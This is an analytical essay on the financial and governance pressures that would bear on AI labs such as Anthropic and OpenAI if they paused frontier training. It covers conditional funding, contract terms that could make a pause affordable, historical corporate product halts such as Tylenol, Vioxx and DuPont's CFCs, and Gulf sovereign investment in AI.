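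The founders also have money at stake, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If a pause cut the value of a founder's shares by $2 billion, charities would eventually bear about $1.6 billion of the loss. The other employees have not made a joint pledge like this.

The balance shifts again when the founders leave. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' share and the employees' special shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The two periods total about a year and a half, though the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts it at about three years. Public shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders choose now.

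The trust's share has no expiry date, so its four directors would still be a majority. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to replace it. The trust might then be harder to overrule than it is today, because the founders and staff would have lost their special votes.

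None of this limits what Amazon, Google or Broadcom can do as suppliers. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom, already a supplier and lender to Anthropic, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November. Broadcom wouldn't need any shareholder's permission to charge Anthropic the higher interest rate if a pause made Anthropic miss its revenue conditions.

### Money that arrives only on conditions

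Investors sometimes promise money and pay only after the company has done something. OpenAI has accepted several deals of this kind:

- In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion. Press reports said that investors could reclaim the money or turn it into debt if OpenAI didn't change its corporate structure within two years.
- In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, partly on behalf of others. SoftBank announced that the total would fall to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.
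- The investment of up to $100 billion that Nvidia planned in September 2025, and later cut, was to arrive in stages as each gigawatt of new data centres came into use.
- Amazon's $50 billion was to come in two parts, $15 billion first and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported that a stock market listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) could satisfy them.

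SoftBank's condition shows how a deadline can put pressure on a safety decision, although it had nothing to do with training and a pause wouldn't have broken it. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if the attorneys general of Delaware and California took too long to decide what protections to demand. OpenAI completed the restructuring about two months before the deadline.

OpenAI would have faced a smaller financial penalty for pausing under Nvidia's plan. If it had postponed one gigawatt, it would have received one instalment late and could still have earned the others.

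Amazon's reported conditions for releasing $35 billion are more worrying, because caution delays both. A lab that stops frontier training takes longer to build more general AI, and Altman gave safety as a reason for putting off OpenAI's listing to 2027. If the money depends on the listing and Amazon hasn't waived that condition, OpenAI is waiting for a sum close to the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027. That would give it a strong reason to decide that its models are safe enough for the company to list.

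How a payment condition is written also matters. Suppose an investor will pay $20 billion if a model is finished by 31 December, and the lab expects to finish on 1 December. The lab could pause for four weeks without losing any of the money, but a five-week pause would cost it the full $20 billion. The people deciding whether to continue testing would know this. If the payment instead fell by $1 billion for each month of delay, or the deadline moved back by a day for each day of a genuine safety pause, an extra week of testing would cost little or nothing.

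Some of Anthropic's funding is also conditional. Zinner reports that Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions, and that $10 billion of that remains after Google bought shares in November. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, counts up to $33 billion from Amazon, including instalments tied to milestones, but Augment trades in private company shares and its figure is hard to verify. Anthropic already has so much cash that losing some of these payments probably wouldn't force it to restart training.

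### Terms that would make a pause affordable

A lab could also agree terms that help it to stop. Some already exist, though hardly anyone designed them for this purpose.

| Arrangement | Does it exist? | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Large cash reserve | Yes, at Anthropic, which may spend it on anything | Shareholders |
| Compute contract that is easy to cancel | Yes, between Anthropic and SpaceX | The supplier, or the lab through a higher price |
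| Right to defer compute payments for safety reasons | No lab has published one | The supplier, which would charge for the risk |
| Funding that pays out during a pause | No lab has announced any | The funder, in return for a fee |
| Cap on investors' profits | OpenAI had one until 2025 | Investors, and whoever receives the excess |
| Lab with no products | Yes, Safe Superintelligence | Its investors |

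Anthropic's cash could cover a long pause, but nothing obliges the company to save it for that purpose. The board could spend it on more chips next year. To prevent that, a lab could put $50 billion in an account that it may draw on only while training is stopped. If the money earned 4% and shareholders wanted 15%, the reserve would cost them about $5.5 billion a year in returns they might have earned elsewhere. That is less than 0.4% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so Anthropic seems able to afford it, while OpenAI would have to raise the money first.

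A deferral clause would let a lab that stops postpone payments on its biggest bill, the rent for its computers. Suppose a lab rents computers for $10 billion a year over five years and can postpone six months of payments to the end of the lease. At 8% interest, $5 billion paid five years late is worth about $3.4 billion now, so using the clause would cost the supplier about $1.6 billion. If the supplier thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab will use the clause, it should charge about $320 million for it, or 0.6% of the contract.

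The real price would be higher because chips lose value while they sit idle and the supplier has to pay its own lenders on time. In a joint pause, every lab with such a clause would also use it at once.

The supplier would also worry that a lab with disappointing sales could falsely claim a safety concern to stop paying. The contract would therefore need a third party to confirm that training had really stopped, perhaps an independent evaluator of the kind Anthropic now lets work inside the company. A legal order to pause would be easier to write into a contract. Many commercial contracts already excuse a company that a government prevents from performing, although they often still require it to pay its bills.

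Pause funding would work a bit like insurance. For example, an investor might promise $20 billion that the lab can draw only during a confirmed pause. If there is a 10% chance each year that the lab draws the money, and the investor expects to lose 30% of it when that happens, the expected loss is $600 million a year. The lab would then have to pay an annual fee of at least 3% of the amount promised. Insurers buy similar protection against hurricanes through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a hurricane hits. But there are long records of hurricanes, and insurers can't cause one. Because a lab decides whether to pause, a funder might demand far more than 3% or refuse. Shareholders also have little reason to pay for a pause that mostly protects strangers, which is an argument for governments or charities to cover the fee.

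Safe Superintelligence avoids some of these problems by selling nothing, so it has no customers who could leave during a pause and no sales target to miss. Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion.

Sutskever's lab also has no income. If it spent $500 million a year, $3 billion would last six years, but at $3 billion a year it would last only one. A lab like this can take its time while its research is cheap, but it becomes dependent on investors again if it needs a very large training run. Because it has nothing to sell, its whole valuation depends on what it might build. Sutskever acknowledged in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to release nothing might change.

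Neither he nor Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive who left to start a lab, created a body like Anthropic's trust, with guardians who can overrule investors, Gioino notes.

### What investors charge for the right to stop

Investors could pay less for a company that is free to stop. Anthropic warned them that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted in June that public benefit status might make some investors discount the shares. The research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 before the filing but thought the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard, partly because nobody yet knew how much control the founders would have.

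A cap on profits can make raising money much more expensive. In the cap example, the lab is worth 1,200 to investors without a cap and can raise 60 by selling 5% of itself. With the cap it is worth 640, so it has to sell more than 9% to raise the same amount. Most investors in 2019 could ignore this, because OpenAI needed little money by today's standards and some were happy to treat the investment almost as a donation. A company trying to raise $40 billion can't ignore it as easily, and investors in OpenAI's later rounds insisted on a new structure.

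Voting control seems to cost founders less. Jay Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites, show that technology companies listing since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that investors demand no discount, because shares that start out too cheap when buyers dislike the voting rules would also do well afterwards. Or perhaps only founders of very promising companies can demand extra votes. Anthropic raised its offer price above its initial range after investors had read about the trust and the founders' share, so those arrangements can't have put many of them off.

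Most of Ritter's founders, though, were probably protecting their freedom to spend on growth rather than to pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) points out that few public benefit corporations are listed, and those few are far smaller than Anthropic. Investors therefore have little history to show them what a right to stop should cost.

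A reader commenting on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* went further, arguing that investors like Google and Amazon must have had more power than the trust or the staff. The reader reasoned that a pause of months or years would amount to leaving the race, and that these companies wouldn't have invested if the trust or the staff could force one. A good reply in the same discussion is that people do invest in things that might become worthless if the likely return is high enough. Investors may also think the company will never use its right to stop.

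That last possibility would make the right cheap to obtain but expensive to use. In the uncapped example, a single six-month pause costs investors 28%. If they see a 5% chance of one, they should pay about 1.4% less for the shares, a difference that is hard to notice among the other things that move a price. But once a lab has stopped for six months, they might put the chance of another such pause at 50%, which would raise the discount to 14%. A lab that expects to need more money would do better to raise it before its first long pause than after.

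## Companies that halted a product voluntarily, and what made it affordable

Companies in other industries have sometimes stopped selling a product that customers still wanted. The table compares six cases by each product's share of the company's total revenue.

| Halt | Revenue at stake | What paid for it | Substitute | Rivals and regulators | Share price | How voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
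| Johnson & Johnson recalls Tylenol capsules, 1982 | About 7%, and 15–20% of profit | The group's other businesses | Tylenol tablets, then sealed capsules | Rivals raised output, and packaging rules followed | Fell about 15% in days | Partly: people had died, but no regulator ordered it |
| DuPont gives up ozone-depleting chemicals, 1988 | 2% | The rest of DuPont | In development | A treaty already required a 50% cut | Product too small for a clear effect | Partly: stricter laws were coming |
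| Merck withdraws Vioxx, 2004 | About 11% | $13.8 billion in cash and investments, and other drugs | Other painkillers | Rival drugs stayed on sale, with new restrictions in Europe | Fell 27% in a day, passed the old price by 2007 | Mostly: a trial had found harm, but no regulator ordered it |
| CVS stops selling tobacco, 2014 | About 1.5% | Pharmacy business | Other shops' cigarettes | Walgreens kept selling | Fell about 1% that day, rose strongly over the year | Yes |
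| IBM and Amazon limit facial recognition, 2020 | Undisclosed, probably tiny | Their other businesses | Specialist suppliers | Microsoft also limited sales, specialists didn't | No clear effect | Mostly: under public pressure |
| General Motors suspends, then closes, Cruise robotaxis, 2023–24 | Under 0.1% | General Motors | Taxis and Waymo's robotaxis | California suspended Cruise's permits, Waymo kept driving | Rose when GM cut Cruise's budget and bought back shares | Suspension: barely. Closure: yes, to save money |

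The Tylenol recall is the closest of the six to a pause, because Johnson & Johnson always meant to bring the capsules back. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. The FBI and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first advised against a general recall, according to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982). The FDA changed its mind after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, and the company recalled 31 million bottles at a cost of about $100 million before tax.

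Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) reports that Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7% but was back at 30% a year later. James Burke, Johnson & Johnson's chairman, told Moore that this was a case "where size helps", and that the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company.

Johnson & Johnson's shareholders may have lost more than the early fall in the share price suggests. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) estimates the loss at about 29% of the company's market value, or $2.31 billion. Its estimate is probably higher because it covers a longer period and allows for the rise in the wider market. It also finds that 28 other drug companies, which had kept selling throughout, together lost about $8.68 billion, nearly four times as much as Johnson & Johnson. Most of that loss came when regulators were drawing up new packaging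 rules.

CVS, an American pharmacy chain, made the most clearly voluntary decision when it chose to stop selling tobacco. It expected to lose $1.5 billion a year in tobacco sales and another $500 million that smokers spent on other goods, according to Chain Store Age. Drug Store News reports that this came to about 17 cents of profit a share. Analysts expected CVS to earn $4.47 a share that year. CVS left its five-year financial projections unchanged. Its chief medical officer thought that dropping tobacco would give the chain a "competitive advantage" in deals with doctors, according to PBS. Walgreens, its biggest competitor, was still selling cigarettes when CVS made the announcement (Felberbaum, 2014, *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales*).

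IBM and Amazon gave up much less. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon barred police from using its version for a year, then extended the ban indefinitely. The Washington Post had reported in 2019 that one Oregon sheriff's office was paying Amazon about $7 a month for the service. IBM's withdrawal was also limited, since in 2023 it took on a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching.

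Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost far more by stopping than General Motors did. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later the company halted its driverless cars across the country. It never restarted its driverless taxi service, while its rival Waymo expanded. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, and General Motors expected to save over $1 billion a year when it closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. A parent company can cover the cost of a halt, but it may also decide that the business isn't worth restarting.

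### DuPont, a treaty and a substitute

For decades most refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements that it would stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard, but it didn't agree to stop until 1988.

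DuPont knew from experience that it could lose business if only one country acted against CFCs. American consumers turned against CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. European governments didn't, so European producers kept selling. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. They were also left with factories they didn't need, which kept prices down for more than a decade.

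By the early 1980s, DuPont's after-tax profit on CFCs was only about 3% of sales, according to Smith (1998). At that margin, the $600 million of CFCs it sold each year by 1988 would have earned it about $18 million.

DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but each was either too toxic or too expensive. Customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were still on sale, so the company stopped funding the research.

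In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont then began to support an international limit on production.

A limit on CFCs also suited DuPont commercially. It expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and smaller producers couldn't easily match the technology or the investment required. If customers bought a fifth as much of the new chemicals at seven times the price, a $600 million business would become an $840 million one. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but they had little reason to switch until governments restricted CFCs.

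Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve CFC production over roughly the next decade. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the resulting shortages would earn the five American producers about $7 billion in profits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

Even then, DuPont refused to go further than the treaty required. Early in 1988 three senators asked it to keep its old promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the science did not yet show "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign paper. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

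DuPont gave no date for ending CFC production. The company hoped to have replacements for refrigeration within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, but had no guarantee that they would pass safety tests. It had recently abandoned a promising cleaning solvent because it was highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995, and said the US government had asked it to. It also said stopping would have "no meaningful impact" on its finances.

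A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week the company decided on the phase-out. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already settled on substitutes in 1986. One of its vice-presidents had also warned colleagues that rivals would announce a phase-out if DuPont didn't.

DuPont's business in CFC substitutes didn't go entirely to plan. Electronics companies started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes because they also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. By 1993 DuPont had invested over $500 million in alternatives.

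INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, jointly credits the science, the substitutes and the treaty. The treaty probably mattered most to the business decision, because DuPont had already found possible substitutes in the 1970s and shelved them for lack of buyers. The science was very important in securing the treaty.

### Merck and Vioxx

Merck withdrew Vioxx, its arthritis painkiller, worldwide on 30 September 2004. The drug had brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, and Merck had no treaty to help it and no replacement of its own to sell in the United States. It had been testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, in a trial that randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. After 18 months, the patients taking Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those taking the placebo, and Merck stopped the trial.

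Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order from a regulator. Raymond Gilmartin, its chief executive, thought the company could have kept selling the drug with a new warning, but he said that patients had other treatments and the data raised questions, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Five months later, a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 in favour of allowing the drug on the market. Merck's decision was voluntary but not especially early, because other research had been raising concerns about Vioxx for several years.

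The immediate costs were large but manageable. Merck's *2004 Annual Report* lists $726 million before tax for returned pills, unusable stock and the withdrawal itself. Merck also lost $700 million to $750 million in fourth-quarter sales and added $604 million to its reserve for legal defence. CNNMoney (2004) reported that the company expected the withdrawal to lower its 2004 profit by 50 to 55 cents a share, or about a sixth of what it would otherwise have earned.

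Merck's other drugs covered all of this. The company generated $8.8 billion in cash from its operations that year and made a $5.8 billion profit. It had twice as much in cash and investments as it owed in loans. Rating agencies downgraded its credit, but Merck still ranked among the top 4% of rated nonfinancial companies. It also spent 22% more on research than the year before.

Merck's shareholders lost much more than the company recorded in its accounts. The shares fell 27% that day, to $33, a loss of $28 billion, according to The Washington Times (2008). That equaled about 11 years of Vioxx sales, so investors must have feared more than the loss of one drug. About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, and some analysts predicted that lawsuits could cost Merck as much as $50 billion.

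The lawsuits cost much less than that. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about nine months of profit, to settle most of them, according to California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*. By 2008 it had set aside almost $6.8 billion for Vioxx litigation. It later recorded another $950 million to settle government investigations, according to Merck.

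Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault* (2007) reports that Merck's shares reached $56 on news of the settlement. That was 24% more than before Merck withdrew Vioxx three years earlier, while the wider US market had risen by about 30%. Shareholders who held on for those three years therefore recovered most of what they had lost relative to the market.

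The $28 billion combines the cost of stopping with the cost of the bad news about the drug, because investors learned on the same day that Vioxx was dangerous and that Merck would no longer sell it. If Merck had kept selling, it would still have faced lawsuits from people who had already taken the drug, and probably more from people who took it afterwards. OpenAI's autumn pauses are hard to interpret for the same reason.

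### The pattern and the missing cases

None of these companies gave up more than about a ninth of its revenue. Of the halted products, Tylenol and Vioxx made up the largest shares of their companies' revenue, but their makers were big and profitable enough to absorb the loss. CVS and DuPont halted products that contributed little to their profits, and General Motors saved money by closing Cruise.

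Rivals kept selling in every case except DuPont's, so a company can halt a product even when its competitors don't. DuPont had more reason than most to insist on rules that also bound its competitors, because it had already lost sales to foreign producers under a ban that didn't apply to them.

Johnson & Johnson and DuPont had substitutes to sell to the same customers, so they could hope to keep some of the revenue. Customers of Merck and CVS mostly had to buy from other companies instead. Because other treatments existed, Merck could stop without leaving patients untreated, which made its decision easier to defend but did not protect its sales.

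This list is biased towards successful halts, because business schools and newspapers prefer those stories. A company that quietly halts a small product gets little attention, and one that halts its main product and fails may no longer exist to explain its decision. A.H. Robins, an American drug company, took its Dalkon Shield contraceptive off the market in 1974 at the FDA's request. Lawsuits drove it into bankruptcy in 1985, even though it sold many other products.

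Broader studies are less encouraging than the famous cases. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), George Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders lost much more from drug and car recalls than the recalls directly cost. Later researchers disputed the result for cars. Recalls are also an imperfect test of restraint, because they usually reveal that a product is faulty.

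The list also leaves out companies that could have stopped but didn't. Walgreens, like CVS, was a large pharmacy chain with plenty of other things to sell, but it didn't follow CVS's lead. DuPont could have afforded to give up CFCs years before it did. Being able to afford a halt evidently isn't enough to make a company choose one.

### Which conditions a frontier lab meets

Merck could keep selling other drugs after it withdrew Vioxx, but Anthropic gets almost all of its revenue from AI, so it couldn't rely on other products to get through a long halt. A training pause would be milder than the Vioxx withdrawal, and more like a drug company suspending its clinical trials, because the lab could keep selling its existing models. But a drug company can earn money from an old medicine for years, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old.

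Google and Meta are closer to Johnson & Johnson because they have profitable businesses to pay for a delay, although Google also needs AI to protect its search business, so it can't treat AI as a sideline. Their labs could also lose their funding, as Cruise did, if shareholders noticed how much money a pause was saving and asked for it to continue.

Anthropic does best on cash. After its November share sales, it has $249 billion, about three times its October run rate. Merck's cash and investments were more than five times Vioxx's annual sales, and Merck also had steady income from the rest of its business. OpenAI has at least $100 billion, or twice its run rate, but is spending it quickly.

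An AI lab's customers can switch to a rival more easily than Tylenol users could. Moore reports that frequent Tylenol users were the most willing to come back, because many had first taken it in hospital or on a doctor's advice. Anthropic therefore has less reason to worry that halting a model would leave its customers without a service, but more reason to worry that they wouldn't come back.

If only one model is dangerous, a lab may be able to offer customers another in its place. Anthropic did something like this when it held back Mythos and later released Fable 5 with extra safeguards. Johnson & Johnson similarly kept Tylenol and changed the packaging. But if a lab stops because all models beyond a certain level of ability seem too dangerous, it can only offer customers its older models.

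To follow DuPont's route, AI labs would need a law that restricts risky models and a safer kind of model that sells for more. Labs able to meet the safety standard could then profit from the restriction, which is why critics of Amodei's plan suspect a cartel. DuPont's phase-out was real despite its mixed motives, so a lab's financial interest in regulation isn't by itself a good reason to reject the regulation. The bigger difference is that no lab can show that a very capable model is safe in a way comparable to how chemists could check DuPont's main replacement refrigerant. They could confirm before anyone sold it that it contained no chlorine, the element that destroys ozone.

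The harm from advanced AI is also mostly in the future. This could make an early pause cheaper than Merck's withdrawal, because a lab that stops before anyone is hurt doesn't face lawsuits from past customers. But it makes a pause harder to justify to investors. Merck had a randomised trial that compared its drug with a placebo, and DuPont had measurements of existing ozone loss. A lab that stops over the risks of a model it hasn't built yet would have much weaker evidence than either.

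DuPont was in a similar position between 1974 and 1985, when it had a plausible theory of serious harm but no direct proof. Despite its public promise, it kept producing throughout and judged for itself whether the evidence was good enough. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary over safety leaves Anthropic the same freedom to decide.

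## Gulf state money in AI companies

Some of the funding for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI comes from governments in the Persian Gulf, so a lab that depends on it may have to consider what a foreign state wants before pausing.

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings. In good years the Gulf states earn far more from oil and gas than they spend, and Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing* traces the funds' origins to the need to invest this surplus. The governments hope the returns will support them when oil no longer does. State funds in the six countries of the Gulf Cooperation Council manage about $5.7 trillion, according to The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026).

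Few investors besides the Gulf states can invest as much as the labs now need. A very large venture capital fund might hold $10 billion, and OpenAI expects to burn four times that in 2027.

Gulf funds couldn't pay for the AI race by themselves. *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026) reports that they committed nearly $54 billion to deals in all industries in the first half of 2026. That entire sum would have covered less than a third of the $187 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised in two rounds during the same six months.

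### Who owns what

MGX is the most important Gulf investor in AI. Abu Dhabi launched it with two founding partners, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026).

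Unlike a typical sovereign wealth fund, MGX also invests outside investors' money. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX's first fund drew investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. According to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, Abu Dhabi had never raised outside money on this scale before.

The table lists the main known investments since September 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later merged with SpaceX, so xAI's investors now own SpaceX shares.

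| Investor | Lab | Round | Amount it put in | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | $122 billion, March 2026, as co-lead | Not public | Not public, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
| MGX | Anthropic | $30 billion, February 2026, as co-lead; $65 billion, May 2026; listing, November 2026 | Not public | One per share for those bought in the listing |
| MGX | xAI | $20 billion, January 2026 | Not public | Musk controls SpaceX |
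| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | $13 billion, September 2025 | Not public | Probably one per share |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | $20 billion, January 2026 | Not public | Musk controls SpaceX |
| Humain (Saudi state AI company) | xAI | Same round | $3 billion, by its own account | Musk controls SpaceX |

Saudi Arabia has much less invested in the standalone labs. According to a headline published alongside 卜's article, Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti state funds spent billions of dollars on shares in SpaceX's June listing, which also gave them a small indirect stake in xAI.

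Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that a spokesperson put MGX's unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion on the first day of trading. At that day's closing price of $97.17, MGX must hold at least 206 million shares, or more than 1% of the company, to have gained that much. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, MGX would lose at least $2 billion on paper.

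### What Amodei told his staff

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares, citing national security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The shares belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala then bought about $500 million of them, so Abu Dhabi became a shareholder though Anthropic had not asked it for money.

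In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian governments can't overpower them.

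He changed course because of the amount of money available. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and wrote that without that money, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls Anthropic's openness to Gulf money an ethical reversal, though Amodei kept part of his old position. According to WIRED, he still opposed building large training clusters in the region because a government could seize or exploit them. He wanted purely financial investments. Anthropic would find out how much it could raise without agreeing to anything else, and refuse any further demands. He also admitted that the prospect of future funding would give these investors some soft power over the company.

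Amodei's memo is some of the clearest evidence that the need for money can change what a lab is willing to do. He compromised on something he cared about because he thought Anthropic would otherwise fall behind. The risk of falling behind is also the main reason labs give for not pausing alone.

Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's next funding round within two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic named the fund as a "significant" investor. Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* reports that the fund wouldn't say how much it had invested.

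Anthropic now needs Gulf money less because its November offering raised $91.6 billion, nearly as much as Amodei had hoped the whole Middle East could provide.

### Votes and the next cheque

Gulf funds can't block or force a pause by voting, because Anthropic's founders hold most of its votes and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. A fund could still have private rights to information or consultation. Investors often negotiate such rights, and companies rarely publish them.

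MGX would have more influence by declining to invest again. When OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion this autumn, MGX discussed assembling a group of UAE funds to provide up to $10 billion of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). The round has since shrunk to $20 billion, and on 1 December Exame still listed MGX among the expected investors.

OpenAI would burn through $10 billion in about three months at the rate it expects for 2027. It could probably survive without that money, but if MGX dropped out, other investors might wonder what MGX knew. They would assume that MGX understands the company well, because it has invested in OpenAI at least six times.

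The same history makes a threat expensive to carry out. Suppose MGX's existing OpenAI shares are worth $15 billion, and its refusal to invest leads OpenAI to raise money at a 20% lower share price. MGX would lose $3 billion on paper. A fund that wanted OpenAI to hurry might accept that loss once, but it would be a high price for opposing a delay of a few weeks.

MGX also has few other places to invest. Semafor points out in *War or peace* that Gulf investors can't move tens of billions of dollars into rivals of Anthropic and OpenAI outside the US, because there aren't any. They can move it between American labs, so a threat to move their money is more believable when one lab pauses alone than when all of them do.

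Such a threat would put much less pressure on Anthropic. It has about $249 billion in cash, so losing a $10 billion investment would cost it 4% of that.

### Stargate UAE

Gulf states also want computing capacity on their own soil, which requires American chips. The US government requires a licence to export the most advanced chips to the region. Investing in American companies helps Gulf governments bargain for those licences. When Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, sovereign wealth funds played a major part by promising enormous investments in the US, according to Martin (2026), in *Gulf’s $5 trillion funds face sharply different outcomes from conflict*.

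During that visit, the US and the UAE announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. A week later, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre on the campus. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in 2026. The UAE promised to match its spending on the project with investment in American data centres.

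Each side had something the others wanted. The UAE offered money, land and cheap energy. OpenAI would be a prestigious tenant, and Washington could decide whether the chips arrived.

The licences came slowly and in small batches. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling, those would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of one gigawatt. American companies operating in the UAE need their own licences. A five-gigawatt campus would need many more approvals, so Washington would keep its influence over the project for years.

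If OpenAI stopped frontier training for six months for safety reasons, it could still use the machines in Abu Dhabi to answer customers' questions, but it might not want the next 200 megawatts on schedule. G42 would then have an expensive building without a tenant, and the UAE might reasonably ask why it should keep matching the investment in America. The UAE and US governments would both have reasons to press OpenAI to carry on. How strong those reasons are depends partly on contract terms that aren't public, such as whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it doesn't use.

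Export licences could also support a pause. If the US passed a law limiting training, it could refuse chips to any country that hosted a lab trying to evade the law, although it couldn't easily recover chips already exported. There is a precedent for such conditions. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, evidently because it valued access to American technology. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board.

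Stargate UAE gives two governments influence over an AI company's computing, which they could use to speed up development or slow it down. In 2025 both governments wanted to build quickly.

### Patient investors or ambitious states

A sovereign wealth fund arguably has less reason to mind a pause than most investors do, because it is saving for the decades after oil and nobody can withdraw their money over one bad quarter. Qatar's fund considers large language models a layer of infrastructure, like mobile networks, according to a person quoted in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). Infrastructure investors usually expect to wait for returns.

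MGX describes itself in similar terms. In *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, WAM, MGX's chief executive talks about adding "long-term value" to AI. But almost every investor talks like this, and MGX's directors do watch short-term results. Varghese reports that at their October meeting they noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies prepared for possible listings. MGX also has outside investors now, and they will expect their money back.

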